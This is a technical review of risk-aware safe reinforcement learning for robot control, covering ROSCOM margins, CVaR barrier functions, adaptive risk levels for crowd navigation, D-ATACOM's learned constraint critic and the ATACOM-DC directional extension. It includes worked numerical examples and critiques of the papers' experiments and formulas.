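They tested ROSCOM in simulation at level 0.99, with PPO as the learning algorithm. On the circle task, its average cost was lower than ATACOM's by a few thousandths at most, and its reward was higher. In air hockey, they report a 50% improvement in safety over ATACOM, again with a higher reward. They attribute the higher rewards to the stable margin, which stops the policy from oscillating in response to noise.

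Gu and colleagues also report a 99% improvement in air hockey over CPO and PCPO, a related algorithm that projects each updated policy back onto the cost limit. This result is little evidence about the margins, because ROSCOM is given the constraints in advance, while CPO and PCPO have to learn from costs. CPO and PCPO also had a cost budget of 25, or 5 in a second test. Gu and colleagues did not test ATACOM with a fixed clearance chosen by hand, which would have been a more informative baseline. They also did not compare the VaR and CVaR margins with each other.

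The amount of noise in these experiments is unclear. The paper's lists of settings give a standard deviation of 0.5 for both tasks, but a plot of the circle task gives 0.05. The circle has a radius of 1, so a standard deviation of 0.5 would require a margin bigger than the radius. In air hockey, if the unit is metres, the same value would keep the mallet more than a metre above the table.

### CVaR barrier functions

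A margin on the present state does not limit how fast the robot may approach the boundary. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, put the risk measure into the control barrier function condition instead. In terms of k, which is negative in safe states, their condition is

CVaR(k(s_{t+1})) ≤ (1 − η)k(s_t), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

Here η is the share of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step, after allowing a margin for error. With η = 0.1 and the same 2 cm error at level 0.95, if the robot is 1 m from the wall, the worst 5% of outcomes must average at least 90 cm. The planned next distance must then be at least 94.1 cm, so the robot may move 5.9 cm closer. At 50 cm, it may move only 0.9 cm closer. At 41 cm, it must not move closer, and at 10 cm it has to back away by 3.1 cm.

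The robot settles at a distance of 4.1 cm divided by η. With η = 1, the condition depends only on the next step, and the robot may come as close as 4.1 cm. A smaller η makes the approach gentler but increases the clearance. With ordinary barrier functions without noise, a smaller η does not increase the clearance.

From any safe state, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the probability of a violation at the next step is at most 1 − α. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that the nested CVaR of k at step t is at most (1 − η)ᵗk(s_0). This bound applies to the risk measure at each step, not to the probability that an episode contains a violation.

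A filter enforces this condition, as with other barrier functions, but the sign is worth checking before implementation. The paper describes CVaR as the average of the worst values of h = −k, but its optimisation formula averages the highest values of h, which are the safest. Kishida (2023), in *A Risk-Aware Control*, applies CVaR to −h and notes that moving the minus sign changes the condition.

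Ahmadi and colleagues tested the filter on a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. A simple linear model predicted the robot's position from one footstep to the next, and the controller chose the step length. The noise was the difference between this model's predictions and the detailed simulation. The researchers found the noise's range from several hours of simulated walking, drew random samples from that range and treated them as equally likely.

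In the first test, a wall stood in the robot's path, and the original controller did not account for it. Without a filter, the robot walked into the wall. With the filter at CVaR level 0.001, where CVaR is almost the mean, the robot stopped around the wall's position but still violated the constraint. At level 0.9, it kept its distance. The filter also worked at level 0.5 with a slanted wall and with a path between two walls. Each demonstration was a single walk, so the tests do not measure how often the robot would violate the constraint.

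### Adapting the risk level in a crowd

In a crowd, a strict risk level can leave the robot with no permitted command. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a controller that adjusts the level at every step. The controller starts with a level close to 1 and lowers it until some command satisfies the condition. A second mechanism enlarges the safety distance by up to 41% when the robot and an obstacle are heading towards each other.

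The simulations tested the controller with five moving obstacles that did not avoid the robot. The table compares the adaptive level with two fixed levels, all with the enlarged safety distance. A run failed if, at any step, no command satisfied the condition.

| Risk level | Success | Collision | Runs with no permitted command at some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, α = 0.99 | 68.1% | 0.7% | 31.1% |
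| Fixed, α = 0.01 | 74.1% | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| Adaptive | 91.7% | 5.8% | 0% |

The adaptive controller succeeded more often than the strict one because it always found a command, but it also had more collisions. It accepts more risk when the robot has little room to maneuver. The proof guarantees only the lowest confidence level that the designer allows. For the ordinary safety distance, that level was 0.5, which permits a violation probability of up to 50% per step.

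DiffCVaR, by the same group, uses reinforcement learning instead of the rule to choose the risk level. The policy outputs a proposed command for the robot, plus a risk level and an extra safety distance for each nearby obstacle. A filter then computes the closest command that satisfies the CVaR conditions. Because the filter is differentiable, training can adjust all three outputs based on the results of the corrected command.

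The noise model is also more detailed, since each obstacle continues forwards with probability 0.6 or swerves left or right with probability 0.2 each, with Gaussian noise around each option. The filter imposes the CVaR condition on each option separately. This keeps each option's violation probability within the limit, so the total, which is their weighted average, is also within it.

With 20 obstacles, DiffCVaR reached the goal in 97.0% of 500 episodes and collided in 2.6%. The 2025 method succeeded in 52.0%, and a policy whose filter was added only after training succeeded in 65.0%. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, DiffCVaR succeeded in 88.2%.

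Most of the benefit of adaptation came from the safety distance. The success rate was 84.8% with both the risk level and the distance fixed. Learning only the risk level raised it to 85.4%, learning only the distance to 92.0%, and learning both to 97.0%. The effect on speed is uncertain because the paper lists the full method's average time as 6.9 seconds in one table and 14.4 seconds in another.

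Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for whole episodes. If the total permitted risk per step is b, the robot stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − b)ᴷ. Their experiments used b = 0.5, so the bound falls to about 0.1% after ten steps, or one second. Guaranteeing a 97% chance of staying safe for 100 steps would require a b of about 0.03%. The filter also relaxes its constraints when it finds no solution, a case the proof does not cover. The theorem therefore does not explain the high success rate in the experiments.

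### How risk accumulates over an episode

Small risks per step add up quickly. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. With a risk of 0.01% per step, it is about 5%.

For Gaussian noise, the stricter limit requires little extra space. With an error of 2 cm, the CVaR clearance grows from 5.3 cm at level 0.99 to 7.9 cm at level 0.9999. The calculation also assumes that the robot is at the edge of its margin at every step, so a robot that spends most of the episode in open space has a much lower total risk.

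Dependence between steps can greatly change the result. Suppose the robot measures the table's height once, before the episode, with a 1% chance of underestimating it by more than the margin. If the mallet stays at the edge of the margin throughout, 99% of episodes have no violation, but in the remaining 1% all 500 steps violate the constraint. Independent noise, as in ROSCOM, is a reasonable model for a flickering sensor but not for a badly calibrated one.

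The union bound holds for any kind of dependence between steps, so at a risk of 0.01% per step, the total risk over 500 steps is at most 5%. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, show that the product formula is a valid lower bound on safety provided the limit on the next step's risk holds from every safe state, whatever happened before. They also note that if the noise is unbounded, the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually, so a guarantee can cover only a finite number of steps.

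Adding up risks can also make a robot too cautious. If a robot takes five seconds to pass a pedestrian and estimates a 1% collision risk at each check, treating the checks as independent gives a total risk of 39% at ten checks per second and 99% at 100. The movement is the same in both cases, and neighbouring checks mostly count the same possible collision again. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) warn in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* that such overestimates can leave a planner with no feasible path, so the robot freezes. Their planner samples complete trajectories for all obstacles and limits the probability of a collision anywhere along the plan.

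Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, solve the same problem with CVaR. They first take the largest value of k along each sampled trajectory and then require

CVaR(max over t of k(s_t)) ≤ 0.

The probability of any violation during the whole plan is then at most 1 − α, by the same argument as for a single step, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. But the planner needs a model of the noise over the entire plan, while a CVaR barrier function needs one only for the next step.

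### When the noise model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the assumed distribution. If the standard deviation in the wall example is 4 cm instead of the assumed 2 cm, the 4.1 cm clearance gives a violation probability of 15% instead of 2%. If the standard deviation is right but the sensor overestimates the distance by 3 cm on average, the probability is 29%.

The probability and depth of violations also depend on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose a camera picks out the wrong edge of the wall in one frame in 25. In those frames the robot ends up 9.8 cm closer to the wall than planned, and in the rest it ends up 0.4 cm farther away. The mean error is still 0 and the standard deviation still 2 cm, but the violation probability is 4%, and each violation is 5.7 cm deep, compared with an average of 0.7 cm under Gaussian noise.

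Kishida's method protects against a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape by using the highest CVaR of any distribution with the given mean and covariance. For a flat wall, this replaces the Gaussian factor with the largest possible one, √(α/(1 − α)). Mestres and colleagues derive the same factor from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. At level 0.95, the clearance rises from 4.1 to 8.7 cm. At level 0.9999, the level used above for a 500-step episode, it rises from 7.9 cm to 2 m, which is more space than many robots have.

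This protection still requires the correct mean and variance. Mestres and colleagues also give conditions based on recorded noise samples, which hold with a stated confidence because the samples may be unrepresentative. The ROSCOM and DiffCVaR experiments did not test the methods under a wrong noise model. ROSCOM assumed Gaussian noise with known parameters, and the simulator gave DiffCVaR the parameters of each obstacle's noise. Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the range of their noise from data, but they treated all samples from that range as equally likely and so ignored how often each error occurred. Their level of 0.9 therefore does not guarantee a 10% limit on Cassie's actual violation probability.

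## D-ATACOM: learning the constraint as a distribution

ROSCOM and CVaR barrier functions add a margin to a constraint that the designer already knows. But for many tasks, nobody can write down a constraint that keeps the robot safe in the long run. Liu, who developed ATACOM, gives the example of prey that can avoid any single predator but runs into a trap when several cooperate.

Distributional ATACOM (D-ATACOM), by Günster and colleagues, keeps the manifold controller and the known model of the robot but learns the constraint. The agent receives the value of k after each step but has no formula for it. It trains a critic to predict future violations, and the controller uses this prediction as its constraint. In the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Liu places the method between ATACOM, where the designer knows both the constraint and the dynamics, and safety critics that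 need neither.

### The feasibility value function

The critic estimates the feasibility value function (FVF), which is the expected discounted sum of future violations under the current policy:

V(s) = E[Σ_t γ^t max(k(s_t), 0)], with s_0 = s.

Suppose an arm reaches 2 cm into a forbidden zone at step 50 and 1 cm at step 51, and stays outside it at all other steps. With γ = 0.99, the FVF of the starting state is 0.99⁵⁰ × 2 + 0.99⁵¹ × 1 ≈ 1.8 cm. The maximum in the FVF makes every other step contribute zero, so a wide margin at those steps does not offset the violations.

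If V(s) = 0, then s is feasible under the current policy. The terms in V are never negative, so they can add up to zero only if each of them is zero, which means that k(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step with probability one. The same argument holds for a cost budget of zero, but a cost budget applies only to the starting states, while D-ATACOM checks V in every state that the robot visits.

When the car is moving at 10 m/s under a policy that brakes fully at once, V is zero at 12 m from the wall and positive at 6 m, although k is negative at both distances. An agent that has crashed often enough can learn this difference without the stopping-distance formula. Because the state includes the car's speed, V depends on speed as well as position, and a change in acceleration affects V immediately. The designer therefore doesn't have to write the constraint k* that ATACOM needs for robots controlled by acceleration.

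Günster and colleagues compare the FVF with γ^N, an earlier function by Yang, Zheng and Li, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. γ^N treats the first violation as the end of the episode. The FVF accounts for the robot's possible return to safety and keeps summing costs after the first violation, so a brief, shallow violation has a lower value than a long, deep one. ALaM's F(s) also keeps summing after the first violation, but it counts violations regardless of their depth.

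V satisfies the usual recursion for value functions:

V(s) = max(k(s), 0) + γE[V(s′)].

### What a small positive value allows

The last layer of the FVF network makes every estimate of the mean positive, so the network cannot output exactly zero and D-ATACOM has to accept small positive values. How much safety does a small value of V guarantee?

No single term of the sum can exceed the whole sum, so γᵗE[max(k(s_t), 0)] ≤ V(s). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean M reaches ε or more with probability at most M/ε. Together, these give

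P(k(s_t) ≥ ε) ≤ V(s)/(γᵗε).

Suppose V(s) is 1 cm and γ is 0.99. The probability of a violation of at least 10 cm is then at most 11% at step 10 and 27% at step 100. From step 230 on, discounting pushes the bound above 100%, so it is uninformative. The bound is also uninformative about shallow violations, since for ε = 1 cm it is at least 100% at every step.

Checking V again in every state gives a stronger result. The first term of V(s_t) is max(k(s_t), 0), so if V(s_t) is at most some threshold δ, then k(s_t) is also at most δ. If the critic were exact and the controller kept V below δ at every step, no violation would be deeper than δ, however late in the episode it occurred. A lasting violation would have to be much shallower. At γ = 0.99, a constant violation has a value of 100 times its depth, so its depth could be at most δ/100. These limits are useful if δ is 1 cm, but they guarantee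 nothing if δ is larger than the deepest violation that is physically possible.

### From the critic to the controller

D-ATACOM represents the future cost as a Gaussian with mean m(s) and standard deviation σ(s), using the same kind of recursion and loss as the original WCSAC, with max(k, 0) as the cost. Its CVaR is m(s) + cσ(s), where c is the factor for the chosen level α. The learned constraint is

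CVaR(s) − δ ≤ 0.

WCSAC uses its CVaR as a penalty in the actor's objective, so a dangerous state changes the robot's behaviour only after further training. D-ATACOM passes the constraint to the manifold controller, which changes the action immediately. To compute how each control would change the constraint, the controller takes the derivatives of CVaR with respect to the state from the network and combines them with the known robot model.

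The slack variable is now μ = δ − CVaR(s), which gives a second reason for a positive δ. Unlike the original k, the FVF is never negative, so if δ were zero, even a perfectly safe state would have no slack, and the controller would treat the whole feasible region as the boundary. With a positive δ, safe states have a slack of up to δ, so the policy can move within the feasible region.

Each step of training runs as follows:

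1. The critic computes m(s) and σ(s), which give the value of the constraint.
2. The policy proposes an action u, and the controller converts it into the executed action a.
3. The robot carries out a. The agent stores the transition in the replay buffer and, if k > 0, also in a separate failure buffer.
4. If the episode has ended, the agent updates δ.
5. The agent draws a batch from both buffers and updates the FVF, the reward critic and the policy.

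Before this, the agent collects 2,000 warm-up transitions, during which the constraint is not yet active.

The FVF describes the policy and the controller together, which creates a feedback loop. Once the controller prevents violations at a wall, the true value of V near the wall falls, which loosens the constraint that made the controller intervene. Similarly, the multiplier in SAC-Lag shrinks after the policy becomes safe. ATACOM's safety theorem assumes a fixed constraint, so it does not cover this loop. In *Handling Long-Term Constraints And Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on the same method, Günster (2024) expects the policy to become safe as the FVF becomes accurate, but does not prove it.

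### Remembering failures

The failure buffer counteracts this loop. The main replay buffer holds 200,000 transitions, a fifth of the million steps in a training run. As the agent becomes safer, new safe transitions gradually replace the old unsafe ones, and the network's predictions for unsafe states may get worse. The failure buffer is smaller but stores only transitions with k > 0, so it keeps them for much longer. Every training batch includes some of them. Ju and colleagues store falls separately for the same reason.

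Old data can also distort the estimate. The FVF takes only the state as input, so a stored transition shows what happened there under an earlier policy. If earlier policies were less safe, the FVF may overestimate the danger of a state that the current policy handles well, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary. A critic that also takes the action as input, like the one in WCSAC, can account for the stored action and use the current policy only to choose the next one.

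### Learning the threshold

A fixed δ would require trial and error on every task, so D-ATACOM adjusts it during training. The designer chooses a budget B for the discounted cost. After each episode, the agent computes C_i, the discounted cost that actually followed each step i. It then changes δ to bring CVaR(s_i) − δ closer to C_i − B, using a Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers. For small errors, the best threshold is

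δ = B + average of (CVaR(s_i) − C_i).

Suppose the budget is 1, the critic predicts an average CVaR of 3, and the cost that follows is 0.5 on average. The target for δ is then 3.5. If the average cost rises to 2.8, the target falls to 1.2. If it rises to 5, the target is −1, but δ must stay positive, so δ moves towards zero.

The threshold δ thus corrects the critic's average error, which is also how Magliano and colleagues describe its purpose. If the critic overestimates the cost everywhere by 2, δ rises by 2, and the robot is as free to move as it would be with a correct critic. The formula also shows that with an unbiased critic of the mean cost, δ would settle at the budget B even if the actual cost were far above B. The controller would then have to bring the cost down.

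### Why the reward critic uses the executed action

The original ATACOM can store the policy's action u in the replay buffer because its controller never changes. D-ATACOM's controller changes whenever the FVF does, so the same u has different effects at different times.

For the earlier robot on a line, an action of 1 produces a speed of 0.10 when the slack is 0.1 and 0.89 when it is 2. If the critic's estimate of the slack changes from 0.1 to 2, old transitions labeled u = 1 describe a motion that this action no longer produces. A reward critic Q(s, u) trained on these transitions would be wrong, and the policy would learn from its wrong values. Günster and colleagues considered this a cause of failed training.

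They use Q(s, a) instead, where a is the executed action. A speed of 0.10 from a given position has the same result whatever the constraint was at the time, so old data remain valid. To update the policy, the algorithm follows the chain rule through three parts:

∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇_u W(u) · ∇_θ π_θ(s).

W is the controller's conversion of u into a, and θ is the policy's parameters. The first factor measures how the reward changes with the executed action a, the second how a changes with u, and the third how u changes with θ. The second factor is easy to compute because a is a linear function of u plus a constant.

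SAC's entropy bonus still depends on the constraint because the controller narrows the range of possible actions near a boundary. The algorithm accounts for this narrowing when it computes the probability of the executed action, but the bonus for a given state changes whenever the constraint does. Günster and colleagues argue that the effect is negligible because the bonus has a small weight and the reward critic adapts quickly.

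### Two formulas to correct before implementation

Two of the printed formulas appear to mix up the mean, the variance and the standard deviation. In the variance recursion, the cross term should be 2γ max(k, 0) E[m(s′)], which uses the mean at the next state. The paper and Liu's slides both print the variance instead. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) prints the mean, which agrees with the derivation.

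The mistake has an effect only in states that already violate the constraint, because the cross term is zero elsewhere. Suppose the robot on the wet floor, whose future cost has a mean of 5 and a variance of 225, also incurs a fixed cost of 1 at the present step. A fixed cost doesn't change the variance, so without discounting the correct recursion gives 1 + 10 + 250 − 36 = 225, but the printed one gives 1 + 450 + 250 − 36 = 665.

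The CVaR formula multiplies its factor by the variance, but it should use the standard deviation, as Yang and colleagues do. At level 0.9, this error would raise the Gaussian CVaR for the wet floor from 31 to about 400. When the standard deviation is below 1, the error shrinks the margin instead, for example from 0.175 to 0.0175 when σ is 0.1. The training loss in the D-ATACOM paper correctly compares standard deviations, so both mistakes may be notation errors that aren't in the code.

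### Tests on three simulated tasks

Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with unconstrained SAC and the safe methods SAC-Lag, WCSAC, PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, which also uses a multiplier. They tuned each method with 10 seeds per setting, then trained the chosen version with 25 seeds. They report learning curves but no table of final values, so the differences below are qualitative. None of the baselines had a model of the dynamics, so the tests measure the combined benefit of the robot model and the learned constraint.

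In the cartpole task, a cart on a rail 10 units long has to bring the tip of a pole to a goal on the far side. The pole starts upright and must stay within 90 degrees of vertical. Because the cart's force and range are limited, it is hard to specify in advance which tilts and speeds the cart can still correct. D-ATACOM learned faster than the other safe methods and had small violations. SAC and RCPO reached higher rewards, but both violated the constraint heavily, and SAC ignored the pole's angle altogether.

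In the navigation task, TIAGo, the mobile robot from the earlier ATACOM experiments, has to drive to a target while another robot, a Fetch, crosses the room. The Fetch does not react to TIAGo and swings its arm in a figure of eight. TIAGo must keep its distance from the walls and from every joint of the Fetch. It observes the position of the Fetch's hand but not the angles of the other joints, so it cannot fully predict its distance from the Fetch.

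This was D-ATACOM's best result, with the highest reward and the smallest violations. Only its policies actively avoided the Fetch, and Günster reports that TIAGo sometimes reversed to let it pass. The controller can use the Fetch's measured velocity to compensate for its approach, as ATACOM does with other moving obstacles. The other methods performed about equally. Günster and colleagues suspect that the detour around the Fetch conflicts with the reward for approaching the target, and that training with a multiplier gets stuck between the two.

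The third task is a simpler version of robot air hockey. A planar arm with three joints must shoot a puck into a goal without exceeding its joint limits or touching the sides of the table. The policy controls the joints' acceleration. D-ATACOM violated the constraints less than the other methods but learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward than SAC-Lag and WCSAC.

Günster and colleagues attribute the slow start to how the learned safe region develops. They plotted it for a mallet at rest on the agent's half of the table. After the warm-up, the region shrank to a small patch by the second epoch (20,000 steps into the run), then expanded to cover much of the half by the hundredth. Until then, the controller kept the mallet away from positions that were in fact safe. The estimates stayed poor in the corners, where the policy rarely moves the mallet.

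D-ATACOM's lower final reward has a different cause. When the puck starts close to the edge, the arm can hit it hard only by moving the mallet beyond the table's limits. Günster and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning the final policies without such starting positions. D-ATACOM's reward rose more than SAC-Lag's and WCSAC's, and its violations fell less. The two multiplier methods had learned to exceed the limits on these shots, while D-ATACOM had learned to play them poorly and lost reward.

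The best policies for this task mostly stay within the constraints anyway, so there is little conflict between the reward and the constraints, and a multiplier does well. D-ATACOM had a clearer advantage on the navigation task, where the direct route to the target leads to collisions.

### Comparison with hand-written constraints and other models

In air hockey, Günster and colleagues also ran the original ATACOM with two hand-written constraints. The first was forward invariant, meaning that a robot that satisfies it now can continue to satisfy it. D-ATACOM, which learned its constraint, performed nearly as well as ATACOM with this constraint. The second was not forward invariant, and with it ATACOM was about as unsafe as unconstrained SAC. A learned constraint is therefore most useful where a designer can measure violations but cannot work out which states lead to them.

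They also tested three methods that use or learn a model, again in air hockey:

- SafeLOOP learns the dynamics and plans ahead to check safety. It became safe, but its policy barely moved the arm. The computation was so slow that the run lasted only 500,000 steps.
- CBF-SAC learns a control barrier function together with the policy and uses the agent's dynamics to enforce it. It matched D-ATACOM's reward, and its violations fell during training, but more slowly and to a higher final level.
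- SafeLayerTD3 combines Dalal and colleagues' safety layer with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm related to DDPG. It also matched D-ATACOM's reward but had trouble staying safe, because its model predicts only the next value of k.

CBF-SAC is the most informative of these baselines because, like D-ATACOM, it combines known dynamics with a learned function. But Günster and colleagues adapted it from a method for another setting, so a version tuned by that method's developers might have done better.

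### How much does CVaR contribute?

D-ATACOM is named for its distributional critic, but the settings chosen for the tests gave the tail of the distribution little weight. Günster and colleagues set the risk level with a parameter called "accepted risk". They define the risk as 1 − α and found that a lower accepted risk led to safer behaviour, so an accepted risk of 0.9 presumably means α = 0.1. The accepted risk would then be the size of the tail, as the risk level is in the 2021 WCSAC paper. The table shows the values their search selected, with the α and the factor on σ that follow from this reading.

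| Task | Cost budget, D-ATACOM | Cost budget, WCSAC | Accepted risk, D-ATACOM | Level α | Factor on σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 40 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.195 |
| Navigation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Air hockey | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.195 |

At level 0.1, CVaR is the average over the worst 90% of outcomes, which is close to the overall mean. If the future cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the CVaR is about 1.2, compared with 2.75 at level 0.9. D-ATACOM's constraint on cartpole and air hockey was therefore almost the same as it would have been with an ordinary critic. WCSAC also had an accepted risk of 0.9 on these tasks, so it was nearly the same algorithm as SAC-Lag.

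The learned threshold weakens the role of the tail further. If the mean m(s) is accurate, the formula for δ gives B + cσ̄, where σ̄ is the average standard deviation over the episode. Inserting this into CVaR(s) ≤ δ leaves

m(s) + c(σ(s) − σ̄) ≤ B.

The average margin for uncertainty has cancelled out, so a higher level α makes the constraint stricter in states that are more uncertain than average and looser in states that are less uncertain. With c = 1.75 and σ̄ = 2, for example, a state with σ = 4 gets a margin of 3.5, a state with σ = 2 gets none, and a state with σ = 0 may exceed the budget by 3.5.

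The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. In the navigation task with a fixed δ, a lower accepted risk clearly made the robot safer. In air hockey with a learned δ, the final violations were similar for accepted risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The accepted risk only affected early training, before δ had settled, when a lower value made exploration more cautious and learning slower. Günster and colleagues note this compensation, but they also point out that the constraint has little effect on the best policy in air hockey.

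The experiments did not include a version of D-ATACOM with a critic that learns only the mean, so they cannot show whether learning the whole distribution improves the method. Its advantage on the navigation task could come from the robot model and the direct enforcement of the constraint, although the tail of the distribution also had the most weight on that task.

### Sensitivity to the budget, the threshold and the model

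D-ATACOM needed the large budget on cartpole because it failed with smaller ones. With a budget of 0.1 or 5, the cart stayed at its starting point and balanced the pole there. The threshold had moved towards zero, so the controller blocked the motion that would have taken the cart to the goal. By the formula for δ, the threshold moves towards zero when the actual cost exceeds the critic's prediction by at least the budget. A fall that the critic did not predict can easily cause this, since a pole that passes 90 degrees usually falls all the way, at a high total cost.

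With a budget of 40, the constraint guarantees nothing about any single step, because the deepest violation, with the pole pointing straight down, has a cost of 1. At γ = 0.99, a pole that stayed down forever would have a discounted cost of 100, so the budget would permit a pole that was sure to fall about 90 steps later and stay down. D-ATACOM's good safety record on this task therefore came from the learned behaviour, not from a strict limit.

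WCSAC was less sensitive to the budget. An unreachable budget only raises WCSAC's multiplier, so the policy can still pursue the reward. Günster and colleagues prefer using a multiplier where partial compliance is enough, but stopping the robot when it cannot meet the budget where violations are dangerous.

They also compared the learned threshold with several fixed ones in air hockey. High values let the agent explore but led to more violations. Low values slowed learning, as expected, but they also delayed safety, because an agent that hardly moves collects little information about where violations occur and its constraint stays inaccurate for longer. The learned threshold started high and fell during training, which gave a better balance. A fixed threshold can still work well in a simpler setting, as Magliano and colleagues found when the agent learned k directly instead of the FVF.

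Replacing the Gaussian critic with a quantile critic made the navigation results slightly worse, but this is weak evidence for the Gaussian critic because both versions used settings tuned for it. Günster and colleagues found that the Gaussian critic predicted more uncertainty, which made the robot safer. They expect the quantile critic to perform as well if the budget or accepted risk is lowered. The quantile critic might do better where costs are rare and large, but they did not test this.

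The last set of runs tested D-ATACOM with errors in the robot model. In the air hockey task, its controller assumed that each joint accelerates exactly as commanded, but the simulator added Gaussian noise and friction that grew with the joint's speed. With larger errors, the arm played more cautiously and its reward fell considerably, but its safety stayed about the same. The agent learns the FVF from what happens in the simulator, so if the wrong model leads to violations, it learns to rate the states before them as dangerous.

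ATACOM with a fixed constraint cannot adapt in this way. But friction is a fairly harmless model error, because it always slows the joints and helps them stop. A model that overestimated the joints' braking ability would be a harder test. The controller also still uses the model to determine which action lowers the constraint. If the model had the wrong sign for one joint, the controller could move that joint towards danger even with an accurate FVF.

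### What still prevents training on a real robot

The agent can learn the FVF only by visiting unsafe states, because all observed costs are zero before the first violation. D-ATACOM reduces violations during training but does not provide safe exploration in the strict sense, and Günster and colleagues still consider it difficult to train directly on a real robot. The air hockey arm that learned on a real table with ATACOM had all 21 constraints from the start.

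They suggest training the FVF on recorded data before the agent starts to explore, which should remove many of the early violations. Another option is to train in a realistic simulator whose physical properties vary from episode to episode, so that the FVF covers a range of possible robots. They expect a policy trained this way to transfer to a real robot without further learning, but they tested only in simulation.

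D-ATACOM also failed on the full air hockey task, where a seven-joint arm has to keep the mallet at table height. Günster reports that it overestimated the constraint and became too cautious to play. The state space is much larger in this task, and the height requirement leaves only a thin layer of safe states.

Inaccurate gradients may add to the problem. WCSAC needs only a good estimate of the cost, but ATACOM also needs the cost's gradient, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the cost well. Günster therefore proposes learning a more structured constraint that combines a requirement on the present state with a simple linear term for long-term safety. For example, such a constraint could limit a car's speed towards a wall to z times its distance from the wall.

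In many tasks, the designer knows some of the constraints, such as joint limits, and only the rest need to be learned. D-ATACOM's controller could accept both kinds, but Günster and colleagues leave open how it should handle conflicts between them. In the tests, the cost also grew with the depth of each violation. Many real systems report only that a collision has happened, which gives the critic much less to learn from.

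Combining several requirements into one cost also causes a problem, which Liu describes as a general weakness of critics that add up violations. In the air hockey task, the cost of a step is the largest violation of the limits on joint angles, joint speeds and table edges. If the simulator measures these in radians, radians per second and metres, a joint that is 0.1 radians per second too fast counts as much as a mallet 0.1 metres beyond the edge. The threshold also has a different meaning in every task.

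Liu proposes a critic that instead estimates the probability that every state until the end of an episode is safe, where γ is the probability that the episode continues after each step. The estimate is between 0 and 1, whatever the units of the constraints. If each state is safe with probability 99.9% and γ is 0.99, the estimate is about 91%. This critic takes the action as an input and needs no model of the robot, so it lacks the part of D-ATACOM that lets the controller correct an action directly.

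## Directional constraints and multi-agent control: two extensions from 2026

Near a boundary, the ATACOM controller slows a robot moving away from danger as much as one moving towards it. Magliano and colleagues set out to correct this in July 2026. In the earlier example of a robot on a line, at a distance μ from the boundary and with A(μ) = μ, an action u produces the velocity μu/√(1 + μ²). At μ = 0.1, an action of 1 moves the robot towards the boundary at a speed of 0.10, and an action of −1 moves it away at the same speed.

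Slowing the robot keeps it safe as it approaches the boundary but serves no purpose as it retreats. A robot that starts 0.01 from the boundary and always chooses −1 needs 4.8 seconds to get 1 unit away, compared with about one second at full speed. During training, a robot that gets close to a boundary therefore stays there for a long time and learns little about the rest of the safe region. The problem is worse with many constraints, because the robot is nearly always close to some boundary.

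### Dropping the constraints that an action moves away from

The new version, ATACOM-DC, changes only how the controller converts the policy's action. At each control step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the drift compensation and contraction terms from all the constraints, as before.
2. It takes the policy's proposed action u.
3. For each constraint, it computes J_k G u, the rate at which the action alone would change k.
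4. It keeps the constraints for which this rate is positive and drops those for which it is negative.
5. It computes the tangent directions from the remaining constraints and uses them to convert the action.

For the robot on the line, J_k G is 1, so the rate equals the action. At μ = 0.1, an action of 1 has a positive rate, so the controller keeps the constraint and the robot approaches at a speed of 0.10. An action of −1 has a negative rate, so the controller drops the constraint and the robot retreats at its full speed of 1.

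The first step has to include every constraint. Suppose the robot is at the boundary, a wind pushes it outwards at 0.5, and the policy outputs a retreat at 0.2. If the controller omitted the constraint altogether, the robot would cross the boundary at 0.3. The compensation term still cancels the wind, so the robot retreats at 0.2.

The printed algorithm removes the dropped constraints from A(μ) but not from J_k G, so the dimensions of the two matrices no longer match. An implementation has to remove the corresponding rows from J_k G as well. Magliano and colleagues also describe an alternative that suits parallel simulations, where different robots drop different numbers of constraints. It sets A for a dropped constraint to a very large number. With A = 1,000, the robot on the line moves at 99.99995% of the commanded speed. The large value must be used only to calculate the tangent directions,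 because using it in the first step would also switch off the drift compensation.

### Does the safety guarantee still hold?

Magliano and colleagues argue, without proving a new theorem, that ATACOM-DC keeps the original guarantee if the model and constraints are perfect, because it changes only how safe actions are treated. Their argument assumes that the controller can always compensate for the drift and that the tangent basis does not reverse the sign of an action. The smooth basis from the 2025 version of ATACOM normally meets the second condition, except with certain equality constraints, such as staying on a sphere.

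The argument works for a single constraint but has a gap when there are several, because the sign test uses the proposed action, which the remaining constraints then change. Suppose a robot moves in a vertical plane between a level floor and a ceiling that slopes down to meet it at 45°. The robot is at the floor, and the policy proposes a velocity of 0.5 m/s towards the corner and 0.6 m/s downwards. This action would take the robot away from the ceiling at 0.07 m/s, so the controller drops the ceiling constraint. The floor constraint then cancels the downward part. The remaining 0.5 m/s towards the corner brings the robot closer to the ceiling at 0.35 m/s, and the controller doesn't slow it because the ceiling constraint has been dropped.

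The robot crosses the ceiling's boundary, and with a gain of 10 the contraction term stops it about 3.5 cm past it. The original controller would not have let it cross. The example satisfies both assumptions because neither part of the velocity changes sign. It also meets the original theorem's condition that the controls can influence each constraint separately.

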